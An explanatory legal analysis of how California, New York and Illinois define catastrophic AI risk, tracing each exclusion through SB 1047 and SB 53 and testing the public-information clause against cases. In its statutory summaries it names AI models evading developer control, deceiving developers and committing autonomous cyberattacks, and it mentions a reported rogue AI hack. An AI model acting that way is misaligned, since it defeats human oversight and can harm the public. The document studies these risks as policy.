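# Carve-outs and exclusions in statutory definitions of catastrophic AI risk

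## What is a catastrophic AI risk in law, and where do the exclusions sit?

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, define "catastrophic risk" in statute. Each statute requires companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models to plan for catastrophic risk, publish how they do so and report serious incidents. The three definitions are narrow and almost identically worded. They leave out many harms that an ordinary reader would call catastrophic, either because a clause excludes those harms by name or because they lack a feature that the definition requires.

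California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). On 27 March 2026, she signed an amending bill that repealed the act's text and replaced it with one much closer to California's, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act) on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies have another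 year before they must publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor.

Only three states have such laws, but developers sell such models nationwide. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the laws' shared template as a de facto national standard.

### Whom the laws bind

All three statutes start from the "foundation model", an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any further training the developer does through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

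A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to this group. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

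### The definition, element by element

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is one long sentence ending in a list, and a risk must satisfy every part of it.

The definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk". Because it is about risk, it applies before anything has gone wrong, and the developer has to judge in advance whether a risk qualifies. On an ordinary reading, "foreseeable" excludes risks nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial ones.

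The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which covers much more than public release. For example, a company uses a model by running it in-house without releasing it, and stores a model by keeping it on its servers, where thieves might copy its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). To "deploy" a model means to make it available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but providing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count.

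The developer's activity must also be such that it "will materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. If a poisoner asks a model for help, the developer's contribution can be material even though the poisoner also caused the harm. The legislature did not specify how large a contribution must be.

The harm must reach one of two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of tangible or intangible property damaged or lost. The natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries are added together, but the two thresholds cannot be combined. An attack that killed 30 people, injured nobody else and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

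All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", and in that incident a frontier model must be doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (theft by false pretense included);
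- evading the control of its developer or user.

The entries differ in the human involvement they require. The weapons entry covers cases where a person wants the weapon and gets help. The entry on cyberattacks and crimes applies only where no person is meaningfully in charge. No state's text uses the word "fraud", although Davis Wright Tremaine's summary includes it among the listed crimes. A fraud qualifies only if it amounts to theft by false pretense or another listed crime.

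The following hypothetical case meets every element. A developer's own tests show that its new model can coach an untrained person through growing and spreading a pathogen, including steps that no public source explains. The developer releases the model anyway. One user follows the coaching, and a single release of the pathogen leaves 200 people seriously ill. The risk was foreseeable and material, deployment contributed to it, and the harm was large enough, of a listed kind, and caused by one incident.

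The statutes leave much of their vocabulary undefined. The California act defines "property" and "model weight" but not "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level" or "cyberattack", and New York and Illinois copied the text without defining those terms. For now, developers' own safety and legal staff are the first to interpret them, because they decide which risks to assess.

### The three exclusions and the equity rule

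A separate paragraph then removes three things from the definition. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from:

- information in a frontier model's answers, when the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source that is not itself a foundation model;
- "lawful activity of the federal government";
- harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

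Each of these exclusions has its own condition. Under the information exclusion, a model's output is compared with books, websites and search engines, not with other foundation models, so a developer cannot argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. The government exclusion covers only lawful federal activity, so it does not apply to a city police department or a foreign ministry. The clause on software combinations is the most oddly drafted, since it describes a harm that a model "caused" without materially contributing to it. It also overlaps with the causal test in the main definition, although that test concerns the developer's activity and this clause concerns the model.

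Under section 22757.16, at the other end of California's chapter, a loss in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as property damage or loss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists this as a fourth exclusion from catastrophic risk, though it removes no type of risk and only changes how the billion dollars is added up. Suppose a model acting without supervision attacks a payments company, wrecks $300 million worth of systems and data, and frightens investors so much that the company's market value falls by $5 billion. Only the $300 million would count toward the billion. Without the rule, a court could have counted the fall in share value too, since "property" includes intangible property.

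### The New York and Illinois texts compared

The exclusions in the New York Legislature's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's word for word. The only differences are in neighbouring clauses that affect the scope of the exclusions or of the laws as a whole.

| Clause | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Illinois Act) |
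|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly available information | § 22757.11(c)(2)(A) | § 1420(3)(b)(i), same wording | Section 5, same wording |
| Lawful federal activity | § 22757.11(c)(2)(B) | § 1420(3)(b)(ii), same wording | Section 5, same wording |
| Software combinations | § 22757.11(c)(2)(C) | § 1420(3)(b)(iii), same wording | Section 5, same wording |
| Lost equity value | § 22757.16 | § 1423, same effect | Section 25(c), same effect |
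| Conflict with a federal contract | Act gives way where the conflict is strict | No such clause | No such clause |
| Government bodies as developers | "Person" not defined | "Person" means nongovernmental persons and groups | "Person" means nongovernmental persons and groups |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts accredited New York colleges doing academic AI research, and the state's Empire AI consortium | No exemption |
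| Sharing a model without "deploying" it | Mainly for developing or evaluating it | Same | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating it |

New York's act also applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a limit that hardly affects models sold across the country.

### Exclusions, limits and thresholds

A harm can therefore escape these laws by three different routes, and commentary on them often runs the three together.

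A scope threshold determines whether the law applies to a company, regardless of the harm its models cause. Suppose a company's largest model took 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the statutory figure, and the model helps a group make a toxin that kills 100 people. The company has no duties under the three acts because it is not a frontier developer.

A built-in limit is a condition inside the definition that leaves harms out without naming them. For example, an unsupervised frontier model might defraud 40,000 people of $50,000 each over a year. Theft by false pretense is on the list, and the $2 billion total is twice the threshold. But the harm must come from a single incident, and 40,000 separate thefts are hard to describe as one. The statutes don't mention mass fraud, so a reader who checked only the express exclusions would wrongly conclude that the law covers it.

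An express exclusion removes a risk that may otherwise fit the definition. For example, a frontier model might give expert-level help with a chemical weapon by repeating a procedure from an old manual held by many libraries, and 60 people might die in one attack. The risk could satisfy every element of the main definition, but the clause on publicly available information would still exclude it.

California's act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which set the act's scope thresholds. The department's list does not include "catastrophic risk", so nobody in California has a standing duty to consider whether the exclusions and limits still make sense.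 In New York and Illinois, agencies must publish annual reports, from 2028 and 2029 respectively, that include any updates they recommend to any part of their state's act.

California's act also directs courts to construe it liberally in favour of its purposes, which gives them some reason to read the exclusions narrowly. The other two states' acts don't include this instruction. None of the three acts specifies who has to prove that an exclusion applies.

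### What depends on the definition

The definition takes effect through the duties that refer to it. The most important is a large frontier developer's duty to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the statutes define as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. It need not mention harms that are not catastrophic risks. A company may include them anyway, but it is doubtful whether the attorney general could penalise the company for breaking that part of the document, since the acts' definition of a "framework" does not cover protocols for other harms.

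Only part of a transparency report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

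The definition of catastrophic risk also affects which incidents a frontier developer must report. Two of the four kinds of reportable "critical safety incident" refer to it: harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows the risk has materially increased. The other two require death or bodily injury. Developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours in all three states if lives are in imminent danger. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that injures nobody and does $200 million of damage usually won't have to be reported. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, called that a mistake. Nine days later, on 18 September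 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on expanded incident reporting, among other measures (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

The ban on false statements also depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that reasonably concludes that an exclusion applies and tells the public "this model poses no catastrophic risk" is therefore fairly safe from liability, even if a court later reads the exclusion differently.

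The definition of catastrophic risk also affects which whistleblowers are protected. In California and Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against certain safety staff who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". New York has no such section. California's section repeats the act's definition of catastrophic risk but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so it also protects warnings about a frontier developer's smaller models. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that contractors had been removed.

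Legal protection for an employee who warns about an excluded harm depends on the state. California's general whistleblower statute, as the committee summarised it, protects people who report a violation of law, so it does not cover warnings about dangers that are lawful. The Illinois Whistleblower Act also protects a good-faith report to a government agency of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and the danger need not be catastrophic. If no law had yet been broken, an engineer worried about the 40,000 thefts would be better protected in Illinois than in California.

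The definition also affects what local governments can regulate. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A narrower definition leaves cities more room, because that clause does not override local rules about excluded harms. Illinois leaves cities no such room because it reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state.

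### Excluded does not mean lawful

Harms excluded from these definitions are still subject to other law. All three acts provide that their duties add to duties under other law and that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". If the chemical weapon from the library manual kills 60 people, prosecutors can still charge the attacker with murder, and the victims' families can still sue the developer to the extent tort law allows. But the acts do not require the developer to assess that risk, describe it in a framework or report the deaths as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.

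A model that falls inside the definition is not illegal either. The California committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular safety standard. Moses likewise writes that no rule in the state's law in late 2026 sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A large developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a model, describes it honestly and follows its own published framework can release the model without breaching SB 53.

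## How did the exclusions get into the laws?

SB 53's exclusions for public information and software combinations come from SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law. Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It was much tougher than SB 53. It required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and to keep the ability to shut a model down. It also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", so the definition of that term could decide whether a company was allowed to launch a product. Penalties ran up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences.

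### From a comparison to an exclusion

The bill at first used a comparison instead of an exclusion for public information. Its first amended version, dated 20 March 2024, dealt with models that had a "hazardous capability". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes this as the capability to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model (roughly what SB 53 calls a frontier model). The harms were weapons that cause mass casualties, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage from a model committing crimes autonomously, and other threats of comparable severity.

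This was a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. It applied to every listed harm, whether or not the harm involved information. That breadth troubled the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not cover the robot, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife.

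Wiener and the advocacy groups sponsoring the bill told the committee they had meant the test to exclude information that a model could provide but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced the comparison, which left a wider loophole, with an exclusion limited to harm from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible". That exclusion now appears in three state laws.

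The committee called its own solution "imperfect" for two reasons. The wording would in effect give advanced AI the protections that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for online information that had itself come from another advanced AI. Wiener promised to keep working on the language, and later drafts addressed the second problem by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a covered model.

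### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support SB 1047 if the Legislature amended it. The letter is the clearest record of a company asking for changes to the definition, though most of it concerns enforcement. Anthropic wanted the state to stop prescribing safety measures in advance and instead hold companies liable when a catastrophe happened and their safety plans had fallen short.

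Two of the "minor changes" Anthropic requested were to the definition of critical harm. It asked for an exclusion for military and intelligence operations in line with American national security objectives, so that a company would not be liable for the government's authorised use of force. It argued that debates about such uses belonged at the federal level. It also asked the Legislature to delete the entry for other harms of comparable severity, which it called a "vague catch-all".

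The Legislature did neither, but it accepted many of Anthropic's other proposals and changed the definition. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained two of the changes at the time in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The public-information exclusion now covered only what an ordinary person could reasonably find, and the developer had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. To illustrate the second change, Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. He wrote that if that person could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, and the developer's model was no help, ordinary tort law would not hold the developer responsible, and the bill was not meant to override that rule.

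In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was "halfway" between its own proposal and the original. It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but was not certain. Its remaining complaints were about audits, court orders, reporting deadlines, whistleblower rules and duties on cloud providers. It did not repeat its requests on military operations or the catch-all.

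The Legislature passed the bill a week later. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, has three exclusions:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model;
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause it;
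- harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

SB 53 later turned the last of these exclusions into part of its main definition, which requires that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm. It kept the software clause as an exclusion but shortened it, which explains the clause's odd wording. SB 1047 contrasted what the model did with what the other software was able to do, and SB 53 dropped the second half.

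### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but he wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not object that the definition of critical harm was too broad, so the veto is at most an indirect cause of the later exclusions.

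Its main effect on them came through the expert group that Newsom then convened, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. On 17 June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report stated that it was not arguing for or against any particular bill, but it advised policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk" and ask whether foundation models present risks beyond those that society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines.

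That is close to the comparison the Assembly committee had removed from SB 1047 a year earlier. The working group offered it as a principle for deciding what to regulate and did not draft a legal test. It advised lawmakers to use a broad range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases, and did not tell them to wait for harm to occur.

### The September 2025 amendments

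Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was supposed to put the working group's recommendations into law. In July 2025, three weeks after the group reported, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was still broad in several respects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The model had to have a "dangerous capability", such as the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with or without a human in charge. The committee's summary lists no exclusions.

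Wiener amended the bill on 5 September, days before the end of the session. In its analysis for an 11 September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways the bill had narrowed since July, all described as changes made "to address opposition concerns". One change added exemptions for publicly available information, lost equity value and lawful federal activity. Another, the "narrowing and refining" of definitions, made the dangerous capabilities part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The software clause is not on the list, but it is also absent from the July summary, so it was probably restored from SB 1047 in the same period.

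The table follows the definition through four versions. The entries for July 2025 come from the committee's summary.

| Element | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human toll | Mass casualties, from weapons only | Mass casualties | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
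| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Number of incidents | One or several related, for cyberattacks | One cyberattack or a series, for cyberattacks | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Catch-all for comparable harms | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public information | Comparison test, no exclusion | Exclusion | No exclusion | Exclusion |
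| Software combinations | No exclusion | Exclusion | No exclusion | Exclusion |
| Federal activity | No exclusion | No exclusion | No exclusion | Exclusion, if lawful |
| Lost equity value | No rule | No rule | No rule | Does not count as damage |

The definition became wider in one respect, because the number of casualties required fell by half between July and September. The catch-all was gone by July, so the September bargaining cannot explain its removal.

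The rest of the September package clearly weakened the bill. Wiener dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers' assessments of models they use internally also changed from public documents to confidential summaries.

### Who got what they wanted

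By September 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The act also contains a good deal of what it had requested in 2024:

- a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents in place of 72 hours;
- safety plans whose content companies decide for themselves;
- no whistleblower rules for contractors;
- no catch-all;
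- an exclusion for the federal government, wider than the one Anthropic had proposed because it covers all lawful federal activity and not just military and intelligence operations.

The match is striking, but it does not prove that Anthropic wrote or renewed the request for the federal exclusion in 2025. SB 53 also omits the central proposal in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, which was shared liability for developers whose poor safety plans contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had justified the federal exclusion as protection from liability for the government's use of force. Because SB 53 creates no liability for catastrophes, that reason no longer applies, and the exclusion instead relieves developers of having to assess and report on the excluded risks.

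The main business groups got less. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further, although they acknowledged "meaningful improvements". In the joint letter that the committee printed, they asked for:

- a test based on the risk a model poses instead of the developer's revenue;
- a statement that developers do not answer for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified;
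- at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty;
- more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents;
- no special whistleblower rules for the AI industry.

None of this is in the act that Newsom signed. Their request about revenue would have extended the bill to small companies with powerful models. In support, they cited the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek and the working group's own warning against thresholds based on developer size.

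Nobody in these letters asks for the public-information exclusion or the equity rule. Someone presumably asked for them elsewhere, since the committee attributed both to opposition concerns.

### Industry pressure or a focus on what AI adds?

There are two explanations for the narrowing of SB 53. One is that Wiener made concessions to companies and trade groups to get the bill passed by the Legislature and signed by a governor who had vetoed the last one. The other is that lawmakers wanted to regulate only the danger that AI adds, so they narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk.

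The committee's phrase "to address opposition concerns" is direct evidence of pressure, though it describes the package as a whole and not each item in it. The timing also suggests pressure. The working group had already reported when the committee considered the July version, which had no public-information exclusion. If the group's advice alone had produced the exclusion, it should have been in that version. Lawmakers also followed the group's advice selectively. The committee noted that the audits being removed from the bill had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and Wiener raised the revenue threshold despite the group's doubts about such thresholds.

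The argument that the exclusions were adopted on principle rests on the longer history. SB 1047 had a marginal-risk test by March 2024, when AI safety groups were sponsoring the bill and industry associations were opposing it. The sponsors wanted to leave out information that people could easily find elsewhere. In September 2025 the committee linked the new definition to the working group's advice with the words "to that end", and argued that each kind of conduct on the list would once have required expert knowledge. It wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a new pathogen.

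That argument works well for the exclusion of public information and for the limit to "expert-level" help with weapons. It also partly supports the software clause, since a model that contributes nothing material to a harm adds no risk. It doesn't explain the other changes. A government can use a frontier model to do things that no earlier technology allowed, so the federal exclusion has to be justified by the division of powers between Washington and the states instead. Whether lost share value counts as damage is a question about how to measure harm, not about how much AI contributed to it.

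These provisions therefore probably have mixed origins. The public-information exclusion was an old idea with a respectable rationale, and the opposition's demands brought it back. The federal exclusion and the equity rule look like concessions, though there was a public argument for at least the federal exclusion.

### How the wording reached New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, used SB 1047's term "critical harm" but defined it as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The act had no single-incident requirement and no exclusion for public information or federal activity. It limited developers' responsibility mainly through a clause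 on intervening human actors.

New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session, and Hochul did so with this act in December 2025. When she signed it, she presented it as building on California's framework and creating a common benchmark for the leading technology states. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the act's definition of "critical harm" with California's definition of "catastrophic risk", including its exclusions.

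New York gave up its definition and also reduced its penalties. The June 2025 text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amended act lowers these limits to $1 million and $3 million. But the state kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so it did not accept everything in the California act.

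The Illinois legislature acted last of the three, and the most likely reason it copied the definition was to keep the states' rules uniform. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to harmonise their rules to reduce the burden on developers, and had named Illinois and New York as states considering frontier AI bills. With a shared definition, a company can write one framework and run one set of risk assessments for all three states. A broader definition in Illinois would have required extra assessments just for that state.

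A wish to go easy on the industry explains the Illinois text less well. The legislature adopted New York's shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties. It kept the exclusions word for word but also required outside audits, which Wiener had given up in California in the same round of amendments that added the exclusions.

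## When does publicly available information take a harm outside the law?

Most of the information in frontier models comes from published text, so the public-information exclusion probably bears on more risk assessments than the other two. The wording that the three states share differs from SB 1047's in nearly every phrase. SB 1047's exclusion applied to information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. SB 53's applies to information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" without relying on a foundation model. The focus of the test has shifted since 2024 from who can get the information to the form in which it is available.

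### What each phrase decides

Both tests begin with information that is "publicly accessible", a phrase neither text defines. On an ordinary reading, information is publicly accessible if anyone can get it without special status or permission. That includes a library book but not a classified report or a company's private laboratory notes.

SB 1047 also had the word "reasonably", so the cost and effort of getting the information mattered. A developer could hardly have argued that information was reasonably accessible if it appeared only in a thesis with one paper copy, held at a foreign university. SB 53 lacks that word, so a developer can argue that the thesis is public because any visitor may read it.

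The phrase "in a substantially similar form" is new in SB 53, and most disputes will probably be about it. It requires comparing the model's output with the public source. A paraphrase of an encyclopedia entry surely qualifies, but "form" could refer to the wording, the level of detail or the way an author has put the facts together. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and this one would add almost nothing to "publicly accessible" if it meant only that the same facts exist somewhere in writing. That favours a reading that includes detail and organisation. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrased the clause as covering information in "substantially the same form as a publicly available source", which also suggests a close match with a particular document.

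The two texts differ on which sources count. The last version of SB 1047, which AGORA reproduces, ruled out covered models, which in general took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The output of a smaller chatbot could therefore count as public. SB 53 rules out every foundation model, whatever its size. Search engines now often put a summary written by a foundation model above their results, and under SB 53 that summary doesn't count, but the web pages below it do. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins is probably not a foundation model, since its makers did not design it for general output. If anyone can use the program, a developer could cite its results as a public source.

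The exclusion applies to particular information, not to a whole conversation. Suppose a model explains ten steps of a dangerous procedure, and nine of them appear in a handbook. The exclusion covers the risk from those nine, but the risk from the tenth can still be a catastrophic risk if it meets the rest of the definition.

### The "ordinary person" debate

In 2024, critics of SB 1047 objected to the "ordinary person" standard in its exclusion for publicly available information. They pointed out that in negligence cases, the ordinary person knows that ice makes roads slippery but knows little about computers or biology. If courts applied that standard here, much routine technical knowledge would fall outside the exclusion, and a developer might be held responsible because its model explained a public textbook unusually well. The critics compared a model to a gifted teacher who posts biology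 lectures online. The law would not hold the teacher responsible if one viewer among thousands used the lectures to make a weapon, and the critics saw no reason to treat a developer differently.

The bill's defenders replied that the test concerned what an ordinary person could access, which includes a great deal that people don't already know. Ordinary people could also use smaller chatbots, which were not covered models and gave them access to most published knowledge. The defenders also doubted the comparison with lectures, because a recorded lecture cannot answer a viewer's questions about the weapon he is building, and a teacher who gave him private lessons would soon attract police attention.

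The defenders had the better reading of the text, but the phrase was still hard to apply. A virology paper may be free online, yet most people cannot follow it, so it is unclear whether its contents are "accessible" to them. Under SB 53, the question is instead whether a plain-language explanation is in a form substantially similar to the paper. That is also hard to answer, but a court can at least compare two documents instead of imagining what a reader would understand.

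Dropping the reference to an ordinary person widened the exclusion to cover information in documents that few people would ever find, but narrowed it by leaving out answers that no document resembles.

### Six cases under both tests

The table gives the most natural reading of each text. "Applies" means that the exclusion applies, so the risk does not count as catastrophic.

| What the model provides | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
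|---|---|---|
| A fact from a textbook | Applies | Applies |
| The contents of a paywalled paper | Applies if the price is reasonable for an ordinary person | Probably applies at any price |
| A plan assembled from facts in twenty papers | Unclear | Applies to each fact, but probably not to the plan |
| Step-by-step correction of a user's mistakes | Applies to standard tips; unclear for tailored advice | Applies to standard tips, but probably not to tailored advice |
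| Text found only in another model's output | Applies if the other model is too small to be a covered model | Does not apply |
| Information posted online after the model's release | Depends on the date that matters | Depends on the date that matters |

A paywalled article that anyone can buy for $40 is public under both SB 1047 and SB 53. A specialist database that costs $20,000 a year would probably have failed SB 1047's test, which required information to be "reasonably" accessible. SB 53 omits that word and sets no limit on price, but California courts must construe the act liberally in favour of its purposes, so they might hesitate to call such a database public.

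For the twenty papers, whether the exclusion applies depends on what counts as "the information". If each fact is a separate piece of information, all of it is public, and the exclusion covers the whole answer. But the useful part may be the selection of which facts matter, in what order, and which published claims are wrong, and no public source contains that. The difference between "sources" in SB 1047 and "a source" in SB 53 is weak evidence that a single document must match, because courts often read a singular noun in a statute to include the plural. The word "form" is a better reason for treating the plan as new. The exclusion would apply, however, if a published review article already contained the same plan.

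Correcting a user's mistakes is the least settled case. Every correction is in one sense new, because no earlier document can discuss this user's failed attempt. But many corrections are standard troubleshooting advice, and mentioning the user's equipment hardly changes that advice. The exclusion is least likely to apply when the model uses details the user supplied to determine which of several possible causes is the right one.

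SB 53's exclusion requires that the information be available from "a source other than a foundation model". A chatbot's answer pasted onto a website may meet this requirement, because the website is literally such a source. A court could instead read "source" to mean the origin of the information, which would keep the pasted answer from qualifying. Developers would then have to find out who or what wrote a web page before relying on it, and often nobody can tell.

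### Answers and actions

The exclusion covers only "information that a frontier model outputs", not a model's actions. For example, it would not apply if an unsupervised model broke into a hospital chain's computer systems through a software flaw that the manufacturer had publicly announced months earlier, because the risk comes from the break-in.

An exclusion for risk from publicly accessible information fits poorly when a model carries out a cyberattack by writing commands for other software to execute, even if the same commands appear on a public website. The attack can succeed without anyone learning anything from the commands, so "risk from information" is a strained description of it. A developer might object that the model only produces text, but applying the exclusion on that basis would remove many autonomous cyberattacks from a definition that names them.

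In practice, the exclusion matters mainly for one entry on the statutory list, expert-level assistance with weapons, and even there it covers only advice. If a model also orders supplies or runs laboratory equipment for the user, that help is conduct, which cannot be similar to a public document. SB 1047's exclusion could apply to more harms because its definition of critical harm also covered a model that gave someone "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

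### The argument from marginal risk

The main justification for the exclusion is that a developer should be responsible only for the danger its model adds. An attacker who can find a document in a library does not need a model to provide it, so assessing that risk takes effort and prevents little harm. Without the exclusion, cautious developers might also make their models refuse ordinary questions about chemistry and medicine, which would make the models less useful to students and doctors. California's working group officially backed the argument when it told lawmakers to focus on marginal risk.

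AI companies make similar comparisons in their own safety frameworks, but they do not all use the same baseline. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that Google DeepMind compares the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks with a world "without generative AI". OpenAI's concept of marginal risk takes account of how other developers behave. SB 53 is closer to Google DeepMind's approach because it leaves other foundation models out of the comparison. If the baseline included rivals' models, each new model might add only a little risk to what already existed, and no developer would ever have a large risk to report.

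Anterola and colleagues also put marginal risk into a formula. The expected harm from one kind of attack in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is this figure with AI minus the same figure without it.

To illustrate the formula, suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and each success causes 1,000 casualties. The expected harm is 10 casualties a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected harm rises to 40, so AI adds 30 casualties a year.

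The exclusion is a much cruder test because it uses public availability as a stand-in for marginal risk. A model might double the number of attempts just by repeating public documents to people who would never have looked for them. In the example, that alone would add 10 expected casualties a year, yet the exclusion would still apply.

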